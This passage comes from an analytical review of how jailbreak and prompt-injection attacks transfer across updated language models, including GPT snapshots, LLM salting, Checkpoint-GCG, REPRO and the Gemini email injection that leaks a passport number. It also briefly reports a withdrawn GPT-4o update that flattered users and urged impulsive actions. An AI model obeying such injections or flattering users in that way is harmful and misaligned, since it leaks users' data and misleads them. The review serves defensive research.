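Choosing the hidden data at random worked less well, with 99.9% of attacks succeeding against version 8 without the filter and 56% with it. The method also outperformed new random starts, new data orders and TRS, which trains several models together so that attacks on one transfer poorly to the others.

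That 56% is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where the filter caught 81% of attacks after seven breaches, so at most 19% got through. The two experiments differ in several details, including how many classes receive hidden data. An owner should probably not rely on either figure.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear classifiers, that they tried only one way of combining the leaked models into an attack, and that training the pool takes a lot of computation. Based on the times they report, training 50 CIFAR-10 models takes about ten hours on one graphics processor, and training 50 skin-lesion models takes nearly two days. They could not test the method on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The CIFAR-10 figures are also for attacks aimed at a single protected class. Without the filter, attack success against version 8 rises from 75% to 86% when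 there are three protected classes.

All these attacks are replays, so the evaluation doesn't cover attackers who query the new model and learn from its answers. It also assumes that the owner notices each breach.

### Salting a language model

Training 50 large language models to pick the best eight would cost far too much. In *Locking it down*, Vörös (2025) proposes a much smaller change called LLM salting. Tamás Vörös works at the security company Sophos, and the results below are the company's own.

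The name comes from password storage. A careful website stores a scrambled form of each password, called a hash. The same password always gives the same hash, so an attacker can compute the hashes of millions of likely passwords once and check any stolen database against them. If the website adds a different random string, the salt, to each password before hashing it, those precomputed hashes are useless and the attacker has to start again for every user. Vörös sees a similar weakness when many companies build chatbots on the same open model, because someone can work out jailbreaks once, on the public copy, and use them against all of the chatbots.

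Salting changes how the model represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that, in several chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers find the direction by averaging the activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Vörös then fine-tunes the model to minimise

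usual training loss + penalty for activations that align with the refusal direction on harmful prompts

The first term keeps the model answering ordinary questions and refusing harmful ones. The second makes it refuse through a different internal pattern. The penalty applies only in layers 16 to 20, where the original direction is strongest.

Vörös tested salting on two small open models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, using 300 jailbreaks for each that all worked on the unmodified model. The jailbreaks came from GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to find text that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. After salting, 2.75% of the jailbreaks worked on LLaMA-2 and 1.35% on Vicuna. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change measurably.

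Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, or a new system prompt, left roughly 40% to 60% of the LLaMA-2 jailbreaks working. The fine-tuning comparison makes the salting result more convincing because both models were trained on harmful requests from AdvBench, which also supplied the test requests, so that training alone does not explain the difference between them. The results also show that a routine update gives an operator little protection if it isn't designed to vary the model.

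Vörös reports no adaptive attacks, such as running GCG again on the salted model, and leaves other kinds of jailbreak, such as those written by another language model, to future work. Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025), a preview of the research, describes the aim as forcing attackers to recompute their attacks for each salted copy. A password salt has the same limit, since it doesn't make any single password harder to guess.

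The comparison with passwords is also weaker because each user's salt is random, whereas the penalty, as Vörös describes it, pushes every copy away from the same direction. He suspects that salting in effect reverses that direction. If so, two salted copies of one model could end up much alike, and a jailbreak computed on one might work on the other. An operator who wanted to rotate through salted checkpoints would need to test whether jailbreaks transfer between them, and the article doesn't include such a test.

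### Why jailbreaks carry over

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose an explanation for why so many jailbreaks still work after a change of model in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers, and it succeeds if at least one answer scores 0.5 or higher.

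They then measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. They took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations at the end of each prompt. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others whose activations lay closest. The similarity of two models is

(neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists) / (neighbour pairs that appear in either)

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, each pair of lists contains 150 different neighbours and the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure compares only which prompts are neighbours in each model, not the activations themselves.

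The stronger a jailbreak was on one model, and the more similar the two models were, the more likely it was to work on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but strong jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. Making a new checkpoint less similar to the old one may therefore be necessary for variation to work, but it doesn't guarantee that old attacks will fail.

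Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity causes transfer. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, which raised the similarity of one pair from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked more often on the original. An attacker could train an imitator of a new checkpoint in the same way, by asking the checkpoint only harmless questions. Angell and colleagues therefore favour putting safeguards outside the model, in separate classifiers.

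This account suggests that variation is hard to get from successive checkpoints of one model. The checkpoints usually share their pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, and differ only in later fine-tuning. An operator also wants the new checkpoint to handle ordinary requests much as the old one did, and Angell and colleagues measured similarity using only ordinary requests. They did not set out to compare successive checkpoints, but Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks transferred better to a fine-tuned model when they were built on the pretrained model it came from than when they were built on unrelated models.

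According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks that bypass text and feed optimised numbers directly into one language model did not work on other models, whereas text jailbreaks often transfer. GCG strings are text, but an algorithm tunes them to one model using its gradients. Salting might therefore do less against a jailbreak in plain English, such as an elaborate role-play, which depends less on the model's exact parameters.

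### Repeating the training

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference retraining makes. They started from 75 language models with a billion parameters each, which came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text. They gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models, and each one answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, the researchers compared how often each prompt got past one model's refusals with how often it got past the other's.

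| What the two models share | Correlation between their weaknesses | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, safety training repeated | 0.984 | 75% |
| Same data, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 61% |
| Different data and different run | 0.779 | 59% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable here if it works at least nine times in ten. The 75% probably understates how similar the models in the first kind of pair are, because a prompt that works 18 times out of 20 on one model and 17 times out of 20 on the other is counted as failing to transfer.

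Repeating the safety training in a new order therefore gives almost no variation. A new pretraining run gives more, but three-fifths of the reliable jailbreaks still work, and pretraining takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Changing the training data as well adds little variation, although the data do affect how often jailbreaks succeed overall.

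The experiment partly supports Ding and colleagues' doubts about random starts. Models that shared only their initial parameters, or only the order of their data, were no more alike than models that shared neither. Yet repeating a run with the same initial parameters and data order produced a model almost as different from the original as a new run did, with a correlation of 0.844. Small numerical differences between runs on graphics processors seem to be enough to change the outcome of training. A new run therefore brings some variation, but the operator can't control what changes.

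Operators also need to find the new weaknesses. The attack template that worked best on one model was still the best after repeated safety training in 67% of pairs, but after a new pretraining run in only 27%. An operator who tests a newly pretrained model only against the attacks that worked best on the old one could easily miss the attacks that work best on it.

These models are small, and the main measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, which overstates how often the models gave real help. But human labels on four of the models showed the same pattern. Commercial developers usually also change their data and methods between versions, so the jailbreaks that survived updates to OpenAI's GPT models are better evidence of what happens to deployed models.

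### Old checkpoints as a route to the new one

Old checkpoints can also help an attacker build new attacks. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, examined models fine-tuned to resist indirect prompt injection. Fine-tuning moves a model from undefended to defended in many small steps, and developers often save checkpoints along the way. The paper's method, Checkpoint-GCG, uses these checkpoints to find attacks that work on the finished model.

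They tested Checkpoint-GCG on two defences, StruQ and the stronger SecAlign, with three open models and 50 examples for each combination. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign, standard GCG succeeded 6% of the time, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG helped only slightly. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded up to 96% of the time against SecAlign and up to 100% against StruQ. The hidden instruction in these tests only told the model to print the word "Hacked". In a smaller test with 20 different instructions, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80% of the time against SecAlign, compared with 15% for standard GCG.

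The method requires more access than most attackers have: the finished model's parameters, the intermediate checkpoints and the full prompt, including the developer's own instructions. Yang and colleagues intend it as a test for developers to run before release. But they also found that an attacker doesn't need the intermediate checkpoints if the developer has published both the undefended and the defended model. In that case, 90% of attacks succeeded on 20 examples. An attack developed on one defended Llama model worked 64% of the time on a related one, Meta-SecAlign-8B, when the attacker could only send it prompts. Attacks developed on models from two other families never worked on it, as the similarity account predicts.

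All the checkpoints in the main experiment came from a single fine-tuning run, and Yang and colleagues did not test successive releases of a product. But if an operator makes each release by lightly fine-tuning the last, the releases could form a similar series of small steps. Anyone who obtained several of them might be better able to prepare an attack than someone who had only the latest. An operator who rotates often therefore has good reason to guard retired checkpoints as carefully as the one in service.

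## Which jailbreaks survived updates to OpenAI's GPT models

OpenAI labels many versions of its models with a date and keeps older ones available to developers for a while after it releases new ones. Researchers can therefore put the same questions to several of these dated versions, or snapshots, and see which jailbreaks still work. This is a loose natural experiment because OpenAI chose the changes for its own reasons and did not list them, so the comparisons show what happened to an attack more clearly than why. Most of the results date from 2023 and 2024 and involve models OpenAI has long since replaced, but they are still a useful record of how replacing models affected jailbreaks on a commercial service.

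### Handwritten prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 on 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred the model from answering, 30 in each of 13 categories. For each question, Takemoto tried 24 handwritten jailbreaks that people had shared online and counted a success if at least one worked. The jailbreaks succeeded on 77.2% of the questions with the March snapshot, 66.1% with June's and 51.3% with November's.

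Takemoto also ran an automated search that used the snapshot under test to help write new prompts for each question, stopping at the first success or after 25 attempts. The search succeeded on more than 80% of the questions with each of the three snapshots. Successful searches on the November snapshot took about four attempts on average.

The figures for handwritten prompts give only an upper limit on carry-over, because they don't show which prompts worked on both an old version and a new one. Of the questions that at least one handwritten prompt unlocked in March, at most 66% (51.3/77.2) could still be unlocked by any of them in November. Individual prompts may have lost more than that, since a question counts as unlocked if just one of the 24 prompts works. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working on every question, which is certainly too simple, that chance would have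 fallen by half, from about 6% to 3%.

The overall rates also include many questions that needed no jailbreak. When Takemoto asked the November snapshot each question plainly, up to 25 times, it answered 34.4% of them, including nearly all those about political lobbying. It almost never answered plain questions about fraud, illegal activity, malware or physical harm. In those four categories, the handwritten prompts succeeded on at most 10% of questions, while the new search succeeded on 60% to 77%. So by November the old prompts had lost nearly all their effectiveness on the more dangerous questions, even though their overall success rate was 51.3%.

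### The switch of February 2024

A second study, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; later renamed JailbreakRadar), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks with 160 forbidden questions. During the study, on 16 February 2024, OpenAI redirected the undated name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version, so developers who used that name got a different model without changing anything.

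Success rates on GPT-3.5 fell for every method except PAIR. The handwritten prompts, which Chu and colleagues had chosen from the most popular on a public website, largely stopped working. So did most methods that disguise a question, for example by translating it into a language in which the model had little safety training. Success rates stayed fairly steady for three methods that search for effective prompts. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to revise a prompt based on the target's answers, and GPTFuzz randomly changes handwritten prompts and keeps the ones that work. The name "gpt-4" referred to the same June 2023 version throughout, and results on GPT-4 barely changed.

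Chu and colleagues plot these rates without listing them, but Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested the same three search methods on the same two versions of GPT-3.5 in *Robustness Over Time*, a study since extended to later models. Between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions, the share of attempts that the model refused rose from 14% to 25% for GPTFuzz, fell from 25% to 23% for PAIR, and stayed at 29% for TAP. Refusals of forbidden questions asked plainly rose from 71% to 98%, so the newer version was much stricter with plain requests but little changed with prompts that PAIR and TAP had found. The two papers share three authors and judge answers in a similar way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

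Meta's Llama models seem to show the same pattern. In Chu and colleagues' main test, the best-known handwritten prompt succeeded on 13% of questions with Llama 2 and on none with Llama 3 or 3.1. PAIR's success rate fell only from 48% with Llama 2 to 46% with Llama 3 and 41% with Llama 3.1. But Llama 3.1 also answered 39% of the questions with no jailbreak, so PAIR added very little there. LAA, the strongest search method they tried, succeeded on 88% of questions with Llama 2 and Llama 3 and on 55% with Llama 3.1. Updates can still lower the success rate of an attacker who searches again, but that attacker keeps a much larger share of it than one who reuses a public prompt.

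### The newest version was not always the most resistant

Liu and colleagues tested ten dated GPT versions. The table gives the share of attempts each version refused, so higher figures are better for the defender.

| Version | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Plain question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 14% | 25% | 29% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 56% | 36% | 39% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 98% |
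| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21% | 50% | 63% | 54% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 34% | 55% | 69% | 91% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 54% | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 14% | 63% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 22% | 11% | 21% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 46% | 22% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 55% | 23% | 35% | 72% |

The middle version of GPT-3.5 was the most resistant to jailbreaks, and the next version lost most of that improvement. GPT-4 improved twice and then got worse. Its April 2024 version refused 14% of GPTFuzz attempts, down from 54% for the January version. Both of these declines would have left an operator who always installed the latest release less protected than before.

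GPT-4o became more resistant with every version, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the attention jailbreaks were getting in 2024. But the first GPT-4o refused only 11% of PAIR attempts, while the GPT-4 released a month earlier refused 63%. Even the third GPT-4o refused fewer PAIR and TAP attempts than the GPT-4 of June 2023. Moving to a new family of models seems to have reduced resistance more than any update within a family did.

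Refusal rates for GPTFuzz prompts also vary by 33 to 42 percentage points within each model family, compared with 10 to 18 for PAIR and TAP. Unlike the other two, GPTFuzz needs handwritten prompts to start from, so its success probably depends on how each version treats those familiar prompts. This fits the other two studies, in which handwritten prompts became less effective.

Updates can also change more than a model's resistance to jailbreaks. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was the best of the three at refusing but by far the worst at ordinary classification. Asked to label sentences as positive or negative, it got 19% right, against 87% for the version before it and 74% for the one after. Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the answer format they had asked for. For a business that used GPT-3.5 to sort customer reviews, switching to the safer November version could have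 broken the product.

### Why the old prompts stopped working

Takemoto suspects that OpenAI fixed these jailbreaks deliberately, since a developer can easily collect and block public ones. The results fit this explanation, because the prompts that failed were public, and prompts that a search had just written could not have been collected beforehand. But nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what it trained its models on.

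General improvement explains part of the decline, because GPT-3.5 also refused plain questions more often. But if the model had just become better at recognising harmful requests in any form, the new searches should have become less successful too. The updates may have weakened these searches more than their success rates show. Suppose each attempt in a 25-attempt search works 20% of the time. The search then succeeds on 99.6% of questions. If an update halves the chance to 10%, the search still succeeds on 93%, although the attacker needs about twice as many attempts on average. Takemoto gives the average number of attempts only for November's snapshot, so we can't tell whether the attack came to need more attempts during 2023.

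OpenAI might also have added a filter without announcing it. Liu and colleagues guess that new safety systems explain the November 2023 version's odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses, but the announcement they cite concerned "GPTs", customised chatbots that users build, and may not apply to the model they tested. The February 2024 results are evidence against a filter shared by all of OpenAI's models, because it would probably have changed GPT-4 in the same fortnight, but they don't rule out a filter attached only to the new GPT-3.5. Chu and colleagues showed that a filter can produce the same pattern. When they put Prompt-Guard, a small detection model, in front of their target models, GPTFuzz's average success fell from 55% to 1%, but TAP's fell only from 64% to 59%. If something like this happened at OpenAI, the new checkpoint was only partly responsible for stopping the old prompts.

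All three studies used a language model to decide whether an attack had worked, and such judges disagree widely. For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label 330 answers to jailbreak prompts that were not plain refusals. About 22% contained a complete answer to the forbidden question. The scoring method from Chu and colleagues' benchmark, run with a small OpenAI model as judge, would have counted about 92% as successes. Two other published methods counted none.

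This comparison is somewhat unfair to Chu and colleagues, who used the larger GPT-4 as their judge and checked 640 of its verdicts against human labels, with 95% agreement. Huang and colleagues also left out the easy cases and required a complete answer. A judge that is equally lenient with every version would still get the direction of a trend right. But if newer models more often reply politely without giving the attacker anything useful, a lenient judge would miss some of the improvement. Scoring is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between papers, but it is hard to see how it could explain why the success rate of handwritten prompts collapsed while that of PAIR, scored by the same judge on the same days, held steady.

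### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Some defects in new versions are unrelated to attacks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, then on 28 April began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

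OpenAI traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update passed the company's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

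The episode supports Goodfellow's worry that a training update can spoil a model its operator has already checked. It also shows why an operator who replaces models often should keep a recent one ready to restore. But a rollback creates security risks. Attackers may already have prompts that work on the older checkpoint, and restoring it undoes any repairs made since then. If the April update had also fixed a serious jailbreak, OpenAI would have had to choose between the two defects or find another way to block the attack.

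### Newer models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree. In July, Huang and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeed less often on newer models. In October, Alotaibi and Ahmed, in *REPRO*, reported successful jailbreaks on every model they tried.

Huang and colleagues applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tried the 660 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within the same family. Their judge counts only complete answers to the original question as successes, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of the 330 hard cases, so these results are less vulnerable to the scoring problem than the earlier ones.

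Huang and colleagues prepared the attacks with the help of only two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, so most of the 12 targets faced attacks prepared on other models. The methods were also public, so developers of the later models could have trained against them. The study is good evidence that a fixed set of known attacks becomes less effective as models change, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could do by preparing attacks afresh on the newest model. A low attack success rate also doesn't always indicate better safety training. The researchers note that some small models resisted complicated jailbreaks because they couldn't follow them.

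REPRO is an automated search that starts again on each model. It needs only the model's text answers and runs on one consumer graphics processor. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it on 36 models from 11 families, including GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three versions of xAI's Grok. On each model it found a working jailbreak for all 50 harmful requests in the main test. In the 211 searches with surviving query logs, the median number of queries was 24 and the maximum was 5,589.

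The 100% success rate calls for caution, as Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge, because the search runs until its own judge accepts an answer and the same judge supplies the reported rate. They had two other models re-score 365 answers. Their table lists 237 answers that the search's judge accepted, of which GPT-4 accepted only 183, which contradicts their statement that the search's judge was the strictest of the three. If the table is right, GPT-4 would have rejected about 23% of the successes in that sample. The three judges agreed least on answers from a version of Grok 4.1, giving the same verdict on only 61% of them.

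When a search continues until it succeeds, its success rate also cannot be used to tell whether newer models are harder to attack. The number of prompts needed is more informative. On Grok 3 Mini, all 20 logged searches succeeded within the first batch of 24 prompts. On the fast version of Grok 4.1, the median was still 24, but the average was 49 and one request took 465. This is weak evidence of progress, because there were few cases and the two models differ in more than age.

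Alotaibi and Ahmed do not report whether attacks found on one Grok version also worked on another, and their set-up makes this hard to infer from the results. REPRO stores prompts that worked in earlier runs, and up to 8 of the 24 prompts it starts with on the next target can come from that store. Some of its quick successes may therefore be old attacks that carried over, and others new ones. Counting how many stored prompts worked unchanged would give an operator a carry-over rate, and repeating the runs with an empty store would show how much the search depends on them.

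The two studies are compatible if replayed attacks are distinguished from adaptive ones. Huang and colleagues' result better indicates what happens to known jailbreaks, while REPRO's better indicates what a persistent attacker can still find. Neither study tested both kinds of attack on the same pair of old and new models, which Google did with Gemini. REPRO's newest targets date from 2025, so its perfect score may not extend to the strongest models of late 2026.

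### One prompt for several makers' models

A single jailbreak that worked on every company's models would weaken the case for rotation, because even switching suppliers would not stop it. The 2026 evidence for such a prompt is thin. In a second experiment, REPRO found one prompt that worked for all 50 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, another on Qwen3 8B and a third on GPT-4o-mini. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test these prompts on requests outside the 50, and they do not report trying one model's prompt on the other two. The prompts are therefore universal only in that each works for many requests on one model.

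The clearest figures on how jailbreaks transfer between different companies' models come from an older study. Chu and colleagues built attacks on Vicuna, an open model, and tried them unchanged on seven others. The most transferable method, LAA, succeeded on 99% of questions with GPT-3.5, 75% with Google's PaLM 2 and 71% with GPT-4, but only 21% to 36% with the Llama models. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, which may help explain the 99%, since jailbreaks built on one model are more likely to transfer to a model it imitates.

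Programs that search for jailbreaks work across different companies' models more reliably than individual prompts do. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite tests of another such program, EvoSynth, which reached 100% success on 18 of 20 recent models in a collection that included GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. If an update blocks an old prompt, an attacker with such a program can find a new one with enough queries.

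## Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 under old attacks and new ones

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tests its Gemini models and how it trained Gemini 2.5, a large commercial model, to resist instructions hidden in a user's data. The company tried both old and new attacks on Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and how well the training seems to have worked depends heavily on whether the attacks targeted the old model or the new one.

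### A passport number and a malicious email

The tests use an assistant built on Gemini that can summarise a user's emails and send new ones. Earlier in the conversation, the user has mentioned private information, such as a passport number. The attacker sends the user an email with an instruction to forward that information to the attacker's address. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant reads the instruction along with the rest of the email. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the information to the attacker. In a second scenario, the instruction is in a calendar entry.

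The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same injected text has to work across different conversations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, explains how the email scenario is scored. The researchers had Gemini write imaginary conversations and kept 500 of them out of the attacker's search. The attack success rate is the share of those 500 in which the search's best injection extracts the passport number.

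Goodfellow's argument about repeated mistakes applies here too. At a 60% success rate, an attacker who sent one email to 1,000 people would get about 600 passport numbers if they all asked the assistant to summarise it.

Three programs search for the injections:

- **Actor Critic** uses a language model to write an injection. The target model returns a score for how likely the attack is to succeed, and the attacker's model rewrites the injection to raise it.
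- **Beam Search** starts with a blunt request for the private information and adds random fragments of text to the end. It keeps the fragments that raise the probability of success and drops the others.
- **TAP**, which also appeared in the GPT studies, tries many natural wordings, including role-play. It sees only the target's written answers.

TAP is probably the most realistic of the three attacks, because an outsider attacking a finished product may well get no probability scores. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that Google makes these attacks as strong as it can because weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

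### How Google built the training data

Shi and colleagues built the adversarial training data in three steps. They generated varied scenarios in which the assistant has to read outside material to fulfill a user's request. They then used automated attacks to place strong injections in that material. Finally, they paired each attacked scenario with a corrected response that does what the user asked and ignores the injection.

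They also left some tools out of the training data. A model could learn to distrust instructions in one kind of document without learning to distrust them anywhere else, and tests on unfamiliar tools can reveal this.

According to the technical report, Google's automated testing for harmful and unhelpful answers can produce thousands of useful examples an hour. Training a model on such examples and checking the result before release takes much longer, so finding attacks to train on is unlikely to be the slow part of this process. In a post accompanying the research, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the training did not significantly affect the model's performance on normal tasks.

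### Old attacks on the new model

Shi and colleagues tested 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5.

These figures imply a carry-over rate of between 11% and 20%. About 1,655 of the prompts worked on the old model and about 324 on the new one. If all 324 had also worked on the old model, the carry-over rate would be

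324 / 1,655 ≈ 20%

But about 144 prompts had failed on the old model. If all of them worked on the new model, only 180 attacks carried over, a rate of 11%. The true rate is probably near the top of the range, since there is no obvious reason an attack that failed on the model it targeted would work on a better defended one.

The 18% average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Every old injection might now work in about 18% of conversations, or 18% of the injections might still work nearly every time while the rest never do. The second case is worse for the defender, because an attacker can try the old injections on a test account and keep the ones that work. If an attacker has ten old injections, each with an independent 18% chance of still working, the chance that at least one works is 86%. An operator who runs a replay test should therefore also report how many separate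 injections still work and how reliably each one does.

### New attacks on the new model

Attacks succeeded much more often when the researchers ran the searches on Gemini 2.5 itself. In the calendar scenario, TAP found an injection that succeeded 94.6% of the time, so the 18% figure alone would have badly overstated the new model's safety in that setting.

Not every attack recovered so well. Shi and colleagues report results for three attack methods in two scenarios, and the average of the six success rates fell from about 89% on Gemini 2.0 to about 42% on Gemini 2.5. They describe this as a 47% reduction, but it is a fall of 47 percentage points. In relative terms the reduction is

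(89 − 42) / 89 ≈ 53%

so the reported figure slightly undersells the result. If the rate had really fallen by 47% in the usual sense, it would have ended at about 47%.

TAP's 94.6% in the calendar scenario raises the average for Gemini 2.5. The other five rates average a little over 30%. Most of the attacks had become much less effective, but an attacker needs only one that works.

Searching again raised the attacker's success from 18% in the replay to 42%, but this comparison is approximate because the two numbers come from different sets of attacks and the 42% gives equal weight to each method and scenario. The calendar result shows more directly that an attacker who searches again can sometimes recover almost all the success lost when the model was replaced.

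Google DeepMind says that the training helps the model cope with malicious instructions that change as attackers adapt. The fall in the average partly supports this claim, but the 94.6% result shows that it doesn't hold for every kind of adaptation, even when the attacker uses a method Google already knew about. The company also says that no model is completely immune and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

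### Which attacks lost the most

The technical report gives results for more models in the email scenario. Pro is the larger model in each generation, and Flash is the faster, cheaper one. The figures below for the 1.5 models come from adding back the changes the report lists. The report's figures for 2.0 Flash differ slightly from those of Shi and colleagues.

| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
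|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Beam Search's success rate fell by 63 percentage points, TAP's by 45 and Actor Critic's by 27. But on 2.5 Pro, Beam Search was the most successful of the three attacks, so the results don't show that the training taught Gemini 2.5 models in general to ignore strings of random text.

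Chance in the choice of conversations can't explain the difference between 4.2% and 63.8%, since the usual margin of error with 500 conversations is at most about 4 percentage points either way. Chance in the search could still affect the rates, because each is for the best injection that one program found. A low rate might mean that the model resists this kind of attack, or that the search got stuck. The rates are best read as minimums, since a longer search or a better program could find a stronger injection.

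An attacker can also run all three programs and use whichever injection works best. The success rate of that best injection fell from 98.4% on 2.0 Flash to 53.6% on 2.5 Flash, and from 99.4% on 1.5 Pro to 63.8% on 2.5 Pro. On both newer models, a single email would still extract the passport number from more than half of the conversations.

### What a new search costs the attacker

When old injections stop working, an attacker has to search for new ones. This extra work matters less the more people the attacker wants to reach. Suppose a search takes 1,000 queries and the attacker sends the resulting email to 10,000 people. That is a tenth of a query per target. Even if a better defended model made the search ten times longer, it would take only one query per target. An attacker who wants to read one particular person's messages has to run the whole search for a single target. The defender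 gains more from making the search longer if it also replaces the model sooner, because the attacker then has less time to reuse the result.

The attacks differ in the access they need as well as in the number of queries. Actor Critic and Beam Search both need the target model's probability scores, so an operator can make these attacks harder to run by hiding the scores. Hiding them does not stop TAP, which reached a 94.6% success rate in the calendar scenario without using the scores.

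### How much of the improvement came from the training

The technical report says Gemini 2.5 is more resistant to injections because of the new adversarial training. The comparison with Gemini 2.0 alone can't establish this, because the two models also differ in their general abilities and in the rest of their safety training. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of Gemini 2.5, one without the injection examples, and run the same searches on both.

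Other results in the same report make Google's explanation more plausible. Google used language models to search for prompts that would make Gemini produce dangerous content. These attackers adjusted to Gemini's answers, and they succeeded 25.2% of the time on 2.0 Flash and 26.9% on 2.5 Flash. So the new generation was no more resistant to that kind of attack, but it was much more resistant to email injections after new training against them.

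This is only a rough control. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer harmless requests, because the 2.0 models refused too many, and that may have cancelled out some improvement in resisting dangerous ones. Still, one might expect the change to make injections easier, since a model that is more willing to follow instructions should, if anything, be more likely to follow those in a malicious email. Google's measure of how helpful the models are and how well they follow instructions was 13.2% lower for 2.0 Flash than for 1.5 Flash, but 13.6% higher for 2.5 Flash.

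The replay result is harder to interpret because some of the old injections would presumably have failed on any new model, whether or not it was trained against injections. Even between the least similar models that Chang and colleagues compared, 59% of reliable jailbreaks carried over, far above the 11% to 20% for Gemini. The gap suggests that repair accounts for much of Gemini's lower rate, but jailbreaks on such small models are a poor guide to how much.

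### More capable models were not more robust

Shi and colleagues had been testing successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and found that the models did not become more robust as they became more capable. This matters for rotation because operators usually replace a model to get a more capable one, and the new model may be just as easy to hijack.

Actor Critic and Beam Search were less successful against Gemini 2.0 Flash than against 1.5 Flash, but TAP's success rate rose from 82.2% to 98.4%. The technical report suggests that the more capable model was better at following the elaborate scenarios that TAP generates. An injection might ask the assistant to play a security officer who has to confirm a traveller's details by email. A model that can't keep track of the story may fail to carry out the attack.

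Google uses the same idea to explain the results for 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model on which TAP succeeded only 64.8% of the time and Actor Critic 52.0%. Google thinks these lower rates probably reflect lower ability rather than better defences. Huang and colleagues made a similar observation about small models that could not follow complicated jailbreaks. Beam Search, which doesn't rely on the model following a story, succeeded more often on Flash-Lite than on 2.0 Flash (75.4% against 67.2%).

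The explanation fits the 2.5 models less well. The report says that 2.5 Pro is less resistant than 2.5 Flash because its greater capabilities still limit the defences. The results for Actor Critic and Beam Search agree with this. But TAP, which should benefit most from a capable target, succeeded less often on Pro (30.8%) than on Flash (53.6%). Perhaps a capable model can also learn more from adversarial training, or perhaps the search on Pro went badly. Either way, capability doesn't predict robustness well, so an operator has to test each new model.

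### Adding a warning to the prompt

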